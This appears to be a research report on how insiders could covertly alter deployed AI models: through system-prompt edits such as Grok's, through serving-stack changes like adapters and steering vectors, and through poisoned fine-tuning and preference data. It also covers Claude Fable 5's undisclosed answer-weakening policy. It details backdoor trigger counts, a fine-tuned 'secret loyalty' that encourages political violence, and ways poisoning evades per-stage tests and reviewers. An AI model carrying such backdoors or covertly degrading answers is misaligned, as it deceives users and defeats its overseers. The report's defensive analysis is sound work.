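Authorized edits to Grok give some idea of what covert changes look like. WUSF (2025) reports that when Grok named misinformation the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates. The *New York Times* then tested the broader effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under prompts xAI had used at different times. By July 11, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on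 social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version that ran without these prompts gave much more neutral answers. Reporters found the pattern by comparing versions, whereas most of the altered answers would have looked like ordinary opinions to a user who saw only one.

Outsiders can make such comparisons without seeing any prompt. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) repeatedly asked a model the same general questions under each of two system prompts. They used software to convert each answer into numbers representing its meaning, then measured the average similarity between the two batches. Finally, they shuffled answers between the batches many times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large.

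This test was right in 95 to 98% of comparisons when the altered prompt gave the model a religious identity, and in 98 to 100% when the prompt made the model believe a conspiracy theory but told it not to say so. In a trial based on Grok 4's real prompt, the test classified all 50 comparisons correctly.

In these experiments, the researchers changed the prompts themselves, and most of the prompts were short. The altered prompts also gave the model a whole outlook, which affected its answers to general questions. An instruction confined to one subject might go undetected unless the monitor asked about that subject. Testing more subjects would produce more false alarms. At the 5% threshold that Kröger and Barkett used, testing 20 unchanged subjects every week would produce about one false alarm a week. Even a real alarm would show only that something had changed.

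### What publishing the prompt achieves

Few labs publish their system prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that, of the eight companies it lists, only Anthropic and xAI had done so for their leading systems. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps, including later changes, since August 2024. The published prompts don't apply when developers reach Claude through their own software, and they omit the descriptions of the tools available to the model. xAI's GitHub collection covered several Grok products, including the bot on X. By April 2026, Willison was calling Anthropic the only major lab that published its chat prompts. xAI may have stopped maintaining its collection, or he may not have counted it.

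Publishing system prompts makes authorized changes much easier to scrutinize. Willison turned Anthropic's archive into a set of files to see what had changed between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Such comparisons are especially helpful with long prompts. One version of Claude's prompt ran to 17,000 words and contained many small fixes for particular problems, according to a review by Drew Breunig that Platformer cites. Nobody would reliably spot one suspicious sentence by rereading the whole prompt, but a comparison with the previous version would highlight it.

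Publishing the system prompt protects much less against an insider, because it doesn't prove that the published text is the text actually running. In the July incident, the lines that xAI blamed had never appeared in its published prompt history, as Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. Someone watching GitHub that week would have seen the "politically incorrect" edit but not those lines.

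xAI was updating the collection by hand, and Willison recommended that it publish each prompt automatically when it goes live. An insider who edited the live prompt would then have to interfere with the publishing system too, or add the instruction somewhere that system didn't cover. There may be many such places. Grok's website once exposed the prompts for a range of AI characters, including a "crazy conspiracist", 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports, and the Future of Life Institute's list of what xAI had published includes none of them.

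Some changes in behavior may not involve the prompt. By April 2025 Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation, although xAI had removed the February instruction and said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspected other controls, such as further fine-tuning. Proving what is running requires evidence from the machines that serve the model.

### How reliably users can extract a prompt

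Users can also try asking the model itself for its prompt in various ways and comparing the results. When OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT, Willison got the same text from several approaches, so he thought it was probably genuine. Grok 4 Heavy was harder to judge. A user reported that it refused to show its prompt, but Willison later noted that a display fault might have been the cause. Text that another user extracted might have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which the model could have found by searching the web.

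In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an AI coding agent to automate this kind of questioning and tried it on 41 commercial models. They counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts gave sufficiently similar results, and by that measure they succeeded with all 41. Telling a model to keep its prompt secret made only a small difference in their controlled tests.

Agreement between attempts to extract a system prompt is weaker evidence than a match with the real prompt, because a model can make up the same text each time. About a quarter of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer. Zheng and colleagues could check an extraction against text recovered from the software itself for one component of Anthropic's Claude Code, and the two texts scored 0.94 for similarity of meaning.

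That is good enough to learn what a prompt is broadly about, but it is less useful for finding tampering, because a long prompt with one added sentence would also score very close to the original. The February instruction was a single sentence. Users happened to extract it word for word, but their screenshots became solid evidence only with Babuschkin's confirmation, which an insider trying to hide a change would not provide.

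## How can the serving stack change a model's behavior?

The serving stack is the software that chooses a server for each user's message, assembles the text the model reads, runs the model and checks the reply. Anyone who can edit this software can change what users get without changing the system prompt or the stored weights that the lab approved. No public case shows an insider doing this covertly, so the evidence comes from two sets of faults at Anthropic, a safety measure at OpenAI and a policy that Anthropic introduced and dropped within about a day.

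### What each part can change

A large service runs several models, with many copies of each, so a router decides where to send each request. An insider who changed the router could send some users to a weaker or differently trained model under the same product name. This might barely change average scores if the substitute is nearly as good as the original. For example, Claude Fable 5 is Claude Mythos 5 with safeguards that pass some requests to the older Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical coding tasks, Anthropic measured 88% for Mythos 5, 82.7% for Opus 4.8, and 84.3% for Fable 5, which fell back to Opus 4.8 in about a fifth of its attempts.

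Next, the software assembles the text that the model will read. A template marks which words come from the company, the user and the model, and other code sets how much of the earlier conversation to include. If the code drops a message, the model answers as though nobody had sent it. If the template labels a user's words as the company's, the model will probably give them more authority. The same code can add instructions that aren't in any published prompt. xAI said this happened with Grok in July 2025.

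Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a setting controls how much of it they do. Less reasoning makes replies faster and cheaper, but generally worse. An insider could therefore use this setting to make a model less capable, but it would be of little use for giving the model a political slant.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the software combines with the model's own. In the common low-rank design, the software leaves a large grid of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner grids, B and A, so that the model calculates with W + BA. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter for it, whose thin grids are eight numbers across on their short side, contains 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. Developers make adapters by fine-tuning, so an adapter can change a model's behavior in most of the ways that ordinary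 fine-tuning can, including by adding a backdoor. The software can use the adapter only for some customers, and the original weights file will still match its reference hash.

A steering vector changes a model's internal activity as it processes text. Each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, h. Researchers can often find a direction v that corresponds roughly to a trait, for example by averaging the activity on texts that show the trait and subtracting the average on texts that don't. The serving software then replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. Applying the vector needs no further training, and the software can turn it on for one request and off for the next. However, the vector may also affect other traits, and a large α can make the model's output incoherent.

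Computers also round numbers as they calculate. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), its models compute the probability of each next word in a 16-bit format called bf16. This format keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 20, it can store numbers only in steps of 0.125, so words with scores of 20.00 and 20.04 end up with the same score. When two words are nearly tied, rounding can change which one the model picks. Lower precision alone tends to cause small, scattered errors, which would be hard to aim at a particular subject.

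A model produces a probability for every token it could write next, and other software picks one. Anthropic uses top-p sampling, which considers only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. A small adjustment at this step can have a large effect. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. If the software adds 2 to the raw score for "no", the odds of "no" are multiplied by about 7.4 and its probability rises to 83%. But the adjustment applies wherever the word could come up, so users would see "no" in many unrelated answers.

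Finally, filters check the request, the reply or both, and can block an answer or have another model write it. A filter can keep a model from discussing a subject, but it can't make the model argue for something. An insider might find a filter more useful for deciding when another change applies. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, an essay from the research organization Forethought, warns that a company could use classifiers to alter answers for one demographic group, one political party or one person.

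### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

Three accidental faults reduced the quality of Claude's answers in the late summer of 2025. They overlapped, and each affected different models.

The routing error came first, starting on August 5. It sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version able to read a million tokens at once. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, and accidentally sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

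The harm was uneven, partly because routing was "sticky". Someone whose message had gone to the wrong server would probably have the next one sent there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one misrouted message. The error was far less common for customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

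On August 25, Anthropic also misconfigured some of its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The misconfigured servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked questions in English got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

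The remaining fault was in a compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip. It traces back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes discarded the most probable token, even when set to always choose it. Parts of the calculation ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable. Engineers added a workaround.

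In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote its token-selection code to fix a precision problem and removed an earlier workaround that it thought was no longer necessary. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for certain models and batch sizes the compiled version returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed the effect in Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

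Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, as complaints became more frequent and persistent. Even then, the faults were hard to pin down. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company announced on September 9 that it had resolved two separate issues, then found three days later that one of them had also affected Opus 3. The rollout of the routing fix was completed on September 16 for Anthropic's own customers and on September 18 for Amazon's.

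Several things slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Testing new versions on small "canary" groups before a wider release didn't catch the faults either. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, especially when users hadn't submitted them as feedback. The symptoms varied between models and chips, so users' complaints seemed to contradict each other. When complaints surged on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

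The compiler fault was particularly hard to track down because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which calculations ran before it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations and promised to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve users. The software engineer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), thought the company should have relied less on evaluations and more on unit tests, which check that a small piece of code works correctly. His criticism is reasonable for the compiler fault, because a unit test could check directly whether the selection code kept the most probable token. But a test of that code would not have caught the routing error, in which working servers received the wrong requests.

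### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem the following spring in the software that prepares requests for the model. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, traced complaints about its coding agent to three changes. Two related products had the same problems, but developers who used the models directly were unaffected.

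On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In internal tests, the model was slightly less intelligent but much faster at medium effort on most tasks. Users could change the setting, but most kept the default, and many complained that Claude had become less capable. Anthropic restored the old default on April 7.

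On March 26, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handled conversation history. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can later refer to why it made an edit. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning just once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, the program went on deleting it at every turn and kept only the latest block. Claude worked with less and less record of its decisions, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

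The change had passed multiple human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, including one that suppressed it in most sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10. It later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see the other relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

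In the last change, on April 16, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction telling the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, unless a task needed more, no more than 100 in its final reply. Several weeks of testing had found no decline. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

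InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the problems users saw varied widely with when they used the product and which features they relied on. As in 2025, the combined effect looked like random deterioration. Anthropic denied hiding anything and told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full. It had announced the lower effort setting inside the product when it made the change, but it gave a full explanation only after weeks of complaints.

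Many Anthropic staff had been using internal test versions of Claude Code, and the company said more of them would now use the exact public version. This would help against deliberate changes too, because employees can't notice odd behavior in a version they don't run. Anthropic also promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, and built tools to make those changes easier to review and audit.

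### ChatGPT's safety routing

In September 2025, OpenAI deliberately changed its serving stack to test a router that moved individual ChatGPT messages on sensitive or emotional subjects to a different model. According to *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, an investigation by the user lex-au, OpenAI had described such routing on September 2 for people in "acute distress". On September 27, users reported that their messages were going to an undocumented model labeled "gpt-5-chat-safety". lex-au cites technical data from the service as confirmation.

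Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the test the next day. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), he said that each switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. The Decoder noted that the switch was hard to see unless the user asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that paying subscribers who had picked a particular model were angry that they could not turn the router off, and that one called the model picker "basically UI theater". A user in the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025) quotes a later explanation from OpenAI that a "Used GPT-5" note would sometimes appear under a rerouted reply.

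OpenAI had authorized the routing and disclosed part of it. Users discovered the rest more easily because many knew their preferred model's manner well and the replacement had a telltale name. A covert switch to a model with a similar manner and no visible label would be much harder to spot.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic approved a policy for Claude Fable 5 that called for weakening answers without telling the people who received them. The policy was disclosed in a document, but users could not tell when it was being applied. It is the clearest public example of a company planning to do this.

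In its launch post of June 9, 2026, Anthropic described safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competitor). It promised to tell users whenever one of these safeguards sent their request to Opus 4.8. Only the 319-page system card mentioned a further safeguard, which covered requests to help develop frontier language models, for example by building pre-training systems or designing AI chips.

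According to the original wording, reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on these requests "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" rather than hand them to another model. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning usually means adapters. All three methods can leave the stored weights and the published prompt unchanged. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. For a service that gave ten million replies a day, that would be about 3,000 replies a day.

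Anthropic was worried about speeding up AI development, and particularly about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that technical limits would avoid helping the developers most willing to break those terms.

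The plan seems to have been hard to carry out. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and, according to Anthropic, apparent distress in the model. The company then tracked the distress with several measures, and the version it launched didn't raise them. But it hasn't published a test of how well that version weakened the targeted answers or how often it weakened others by mistake. Similar failures might expose a clumsy attempt by an insider.

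Criticism began within hours of the release. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, software developer Ready (2026) pointed out that ordinary companies now train AI models too. He had built a custom search-ranking model for his small travel app. If Claude gave him bad advice about it, he would not be able to tell whether Claude had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden restriction had applied.

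Other critics objected to what the policy would do to research and competition. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, as saying that the policy made Anthropic look "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai said Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behavior.

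Another problem, raised in Forethought's essay, is that the hidden safeguard conflicted with Claude's constitution, the document Anthropic uses to train the model's character. The constitution tells Claude to either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, but the safeguard made the deployed system fall short without disclosing it. Training a model to be honest therefore doesn't guarantee honest answers from the product. The essay recommends that companies pledge not to make undisclosed, conditional changes of this kind, and that they apply their published standards to the whole deployed system. A pledge would at least give employees a clear reason to report violations, though outsiders would still need a way to check compliance.

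Anthropic reversed the policy on June 10, according to Fortune (2026). It apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and published a revised system card on June 11. Under the revised policy, the Claude apps pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and tell users which model answered. For developers who reach the model through their own software, Anthropic by default blocks the request and returns a reason. The company warned that more harmless requests might trigger the safeguards while it refined them. It kept the restriction itself, which Willison would have preferred it to drop.

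Anthropic wrote in its April postmortem on Claude Code, less than seven weeks before the release, "We never intentionally degrade our models". That statement responded to complaints of a general decline in quality, and the Fable 5 policy applied to a narrow set of requests. But a customer relying on the statement would have had to find one paragraph in a very long document to learn that it no longer held for everyone.

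### Reach, delay and deliberate misuse

| Change | What it affected | Time until Anthropic began a fix or announced a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 30 days |
| TPU misconfiguration | Some requests to three models | 8 days |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to two other models | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 |
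| Lower reasoning effort | Claude Code users who kept the default | 34 days |
| Deleted reasoning | Claude Code sessions resumed after an hour | 15 days |
| Length limits in the prompt | Claude Code | 4 days |
| Fable 5's hidden limits | An estimated 0.03% of traffic | 1 day |

Only some of these times measure how long a problem stayed hidden. Anthropic knew about the lower effort setting from the start and took 34 days to decide it had been a mistake. The Fable 5 figure isn't a detection time either, because Anthropic had disclosed the limits itself.

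The routing error is the most useful case for estimating the delay. It affected under 1% of Sonnet 4 requests for its first 24 days, and Anthropic found it only after the unrelated change on August 29 caused it to affect many more. Without that change, the error might well have lasted longer. An insider who wanted to affect a small share of users would also avoid obvious symptoms like the Thai characters and broken code, which gave people something specific to report.

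A deliberate change would be easier to catch in some respects. Reviewers missed the Claude Code bug, which was a subtle mistake in a sensible feature. A reviewer who saw a rule that weakened answers for one political party would be much less likely to mistake it for routine work. Labs don't publish how many employees can change the serving stack without review, so outsiders can't tell how much protection review gives.

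Anthropic requires all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic to be kept for 30 days and logs every time an employee looks at it. The company introduced the retention rule to detect misuse and reduce false alarms, but the same records could help it reconstruct what a suspicious change had done. They would be less helpful if nobody suspected the change for more than a month. Outsiders don't have these records, so they would need to compare answers statistically or get hardware evidence of what the servers were running.

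It is also unclear how much of the work an insider would have to do. To weaken selected answers, Anthropic had to build a classifier, develop the interventions and test them on the model, which probably took a team. Once a company has such a system, an insider with access might only need to change which requests it applies to. Forethought worries that governments could press companies to use this capability for government purposes, as they have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech.

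## What can poisoned fine-tuning and preference data do?

Poisoned post-training data changes a model's weights before the lab tests and approves them, whereas edits to a system prompt or to serving software leave the weights unchanged. Almost everything known about this route comes from researchers who poisoned their own models, most of which were much smaller than the ones labs sell. Their experiments suggest that training a model to give a simple response to a cue takes surprisingly little poisoned data, and that anything more complicated takes far more.

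### How examples and preferences change a model

In SFT, each example pairs a prompt with an answer. The training software measures the probability the model assigns to each token of the answer, then adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. Tokens with a low probability cause larger adjustments. The adjustment to a token's score is proportional to one minus its probability, so it is about ten times as large for a token at 1% (0.99) as for one at 90% (0.1).

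This helps explain why a small, consistent set of examples can have a disproportionate effect. Most ordinary examples teach the model things it has nearly learned already, and they push the weights in many directions. But if 250 examples all contain the same odd phrase followed by the same odd answer, the model initially predicts that answer poorly, and every example pushes the weights the same way. The rest of the dataset does little to counteract this, because the phrase never appears in it. Changing the answers to ordinary questions would be harder, because the poisoned examples would have to compete with all the good answers to those questions.

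With preference pairs, the reward model gives each answer a score, r. The probability that the answer labeled better wins is 1/(1 + e^−(r_better − r_worse)), so a 2-point lead means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make that answer likely to win. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. With either method, someone can poison a pair by swapping the labels, without writing any new text.

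Poisoned preference pairs have a less direct effect when the lab uses them to train a reward model, because reinforcement learning can't strengthen a bad answer that the model being fine-tuned never gives.

### How many examples a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers pre-trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest models needed no more than about 250, even though they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers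 used to describe poisoning by the percentage of the data that an attacker controlled, which made attacks on very large datasets look impractical.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, but it would be of little use to most insiders. They also tested these models straight after pre-training, and wrote that they had not established whether such backdoors survive realistic post-training or whether more complex behaviors need more data.

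*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports discouraging results for attackers on both points. It tested a more complex backdoor, meant for models that act as agents, in a model with 4 billion weights that then went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. After those stages, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 or 50,000 poisoned documents, even with 32 attempts at each prompt. When the poison made up 0.1% of the data, or roughly 500,000 documents, the trigger worked on 20%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but together they are a good reason to doubt that 250 documents are enough for every behavior an attacker might want.

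Fine-tuning is more within an insider's reach. In separate experiments, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. For the Llama model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests.

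*SilentCall* (2026) found the same pattern for a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly call a tool. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion weights, the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Successful backdoors became common at about 1,000 examples. The number needed therefore varies with the behavior and probably with the training method, but a larger clean dataset offers little protection by itself. A thousand examples would be about 0.01% of the 9 million that Amazon's team assembled for Rufus-Air, although nobody has published such a test on a dataset of that size.

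### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean examples can make poisoned ones more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained models on 600 requests to name a bird, each from a user called Michael and answered with an obsolete 19th-century name. These models answered unrelated questions from "Michael" in a 19th-century style at most 10% of the time. When the researchers added to the training data 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names, the rate rose to 72% in one model and 77% in another. It stayed low for other users.

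They explain this with a simple regression. Suppose the model attributes the old-fashioned style partly to the task, naming birds, and partly to the trigger, the name Michael:

style = a × task + b × trigger

In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data can't separate a from b. The way training limits changes to the weights favors tying the style to the task, so the style appears only with questions about birds. The clean examples contain the task without the style, which pushes a toward zero and leaves b to account for the style. The name Michael then triggers the style in any conversation. Clarke and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but have not proven it.

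The effect was smaller for harmful behavior. The training examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria, under a system prompt that asked it to do so. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7% in a model with 8 billion weights. Still, a lab that checked a suspicious batch by fine-tuning a model on it alone might find nothing wrong, then get a backdoor when it trained on the full mixture.

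### Poisoned preferences

In an early study of poisoned preference data, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest labeler. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and about 42,500 public comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make models less harmful. They added a trigger to some of the prompts and swapped the labels on those pairs. Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, or 212, cut the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer from about 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Corrupting the finished chat model was much harder and took about 5% of the pairs, or some 2,100.

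Rando and Tramèr thought poisoning 5% of the data was probably impractical. That is reasonable for one labeler among many, but an employee who can edit the whole dataset would find it much easier.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared 22 models, mostly using DPO. In one test they poisoned 3% of the preference pairs so that a trigger would make the model mention a brand or political subject, such as Tesla or Trump. Averaged over four subjects, the increase in mentions varied across models from less than 1 percentage point to about 82. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. In another test, with 5% of the pairs poisoned, the trigger made the models much less helpful but changed their honesty far less. An attack's success on one model is therefore a poor guide to whether it will work on another model or with a different aim.

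New cues could also trigger the planted behavior. Fu and colleagues marked poisoned pairs with the years 2024 and 2025 and clean pairs with 2022 and 2023. The models also misbehaved when the prompt gave the year as 2026 or 2027, which appeared nowhere in the data.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, studied DPO in three models with about 7 billion weights each. To create a backdoor for harmful answers, they had to poison 4 to 5% of the preference pairs when they chose them at random, but only 0.5% when they chose the most influential ones. Finding those pairs required a model already trained on the clean data, which some employees would have but an outside labeler normally wouldn't. Making the models more harmful without a trigger took about 25% of the pairs, even with careful selection.

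Later work has qualified these results. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyzed mathematically how many comparisons an attacker would need to impose a chosen behavior. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), the analysis showed that an attacker who can only add comparisons may need a large number. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers poisoned 10% of the pairs to make two models negative about AI whenever the subject came up. The attack had some effect on both models, but the learned preference carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts.

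The most important change concerns attacks on more than one training stage. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) first poisoned only the SFT data of four models with up to 8 billion weights. About 90 poisoned examples out of 24,500 produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Preference training on clean data, with either DPO or a reward model, then brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

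They then poisoned both the SFT data and the preference data. In their smallest model, about 22 poisoned SFT examples and no more than 1% of the preference pairs were enough for a success rate near 100% after DPO. Without the poisoned SFT examples, reaching that rate took 2% of the pairs. With a reward model, neither poisoned SFT data nor 5% poisoned pairs had much effect alone, but the combination worked.

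This casts some doubt on the 2023 result. Rando and Tramèr had also included the poisoned data in SFT, for simplicity, but wrote that the attack worked without this step. Sanderson and colleagues found that it didn't in their own setup. If they are right, an insider who can reach only the preference data is less dangerous than the earlier work implied, and one who can reach both datasets is more dangerous. In that case, a lab could also test each stage separately, find both attacks negligible, and miss the effect of combining them.

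### From a triggered response to a hidden aim

| Aim | Closest demonstration | Poisoned data used | What remains undemonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple response to a trigger | Gibberish, answers to harmful requests, hidden tool calls | 250 documents in pre-training; about 90 to 1,000 examples in SFT | Reliable survival through a leading lab's full training process |
| Broad bias with no trigger | More harmful answers in general | About 25% of preference pairs | The same effect from a small share of the data |
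| Coherent hidden aim | Encouraging extreme acts that favor one politician, in narrow circumstances | About 60,000 conversations, including examples of when not to do so | Planning for that politician's benefit across many situations |

A broad bias needs more data than a slant on a single subject because it has to outweigh the good examples. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Wan and colleagues in which about 100 SFT examples made a model treat chosen phrases negatively. The 25% figure is also for someone who alters individual pairs. An insider who wrote the labelers' instructions could influence many more pairs, but many people would read those instructions.

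*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) comes closest to demonstrating a planted aim. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage political violence, sabotage or terrorism when a user already held extreme views and acting on them would help one particular politician. The models did so in about 70% of test conversations that met both conditions. They almost never did so for a different politician or when the user's views were not extreme.

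This took about 60,000 training conversations. In the same setup, a backdoor that made the model answer a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence reached a 100% success rate with fewer than 900 examples. Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the loyalty being a more complex behavior. The models also showed the loyalty less reliably when an automated auditor ran the conversations, even though the auditor knew what to look for.

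The word "loyalty" overstates this result in one respect. The models learned when to give a certain kind of advice, but the experiment doesn't show them working out what would benefit the politician and then pursuing it in, say, a coding task. Banerjee and Aarne argue that the difference depends mainly on the model's abilities, so the same poisoned data might produce a simple bias in a weak model and deliberate scheming in a stronger one. This is plausible, but no experiment here tests it.

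Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) treats the worst outcomes as a future risk, expected to become possible once AI matches human experts at AI research, because a secretly loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. In January 2026, its author thought that testing a finished model's behavior could probably still catch a secret loyalty. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this is less reassuring now.

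### Would a reviewer notice?

Suppose 250 of 100,000 SFT examples are poisoned and a reviewer reads a random sample of 1,000 (1%). Each poisoned example has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 250 are left out is about 0.99^250, or 8%, so the reviewer has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one.

But a reviewer may see a poisoned example without recognizing it. If the reviewer recognizes half of the poisoned examples they see, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.995^250, or about 71%. The chance falls to 22% if they recognize one in ten, and to 2.5% if they recognize one in a hundred.

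Poisoned examples are also harder to find in a larger dataset. If the dataset grows to 9 million examples, still with 250 poisoned ones, a reviewer who reads 1,000 has less than a 3% chance of seeing any. Reading 1% of the dataset would restore the original odds, but those 90,000 examples would take 1,500 hours at a minute each.

How easily a reviewer can spot a poisoned example depends on its purpose. A detailed answer to a dangerous request stands out, but a preference pair with swapped labels can look ordinary because honest labelers often disagree. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, the bird names were correct answers, so a reviewer would have had to notice that only one user ever got the old names.

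AI reviewers can read much more data than people can. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each of their mixed datasets were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations given the highest rating came from the poisoned set. When about 3% was poisoned, one of three did. One confirmed example is enough to start an investigation, but these numbers are tiny, and conversations that encourage terrorism are among the easiest kinds of poisoned data to recognize. Banerjee and Aarne cite other experiments showing that content filters alone can miss poisoned data.

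### What provenance records can establish

Data provenance, the record of where each example came from and what happened to it afterwards, can help even when the content looks innocent. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that labs record the source address and collection time of web text, the model that wrote each synthetic example, and every filter and edit applied to a dataset. They also recommend using storage that nobody can silently overwrite and regularly checking the data's hashes against the recorded ones.

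If a reviewer recognizes one poisoned example, investigators can use these records to pull up everything else from the same source, person or day, and perhaps find the other 249. If the records also show which data went into each training run, investigators can work out which checkpoints to distrust. Ordinary login records helped in a similar way in the ByteDance case, once colleagues knew which machine to look at.

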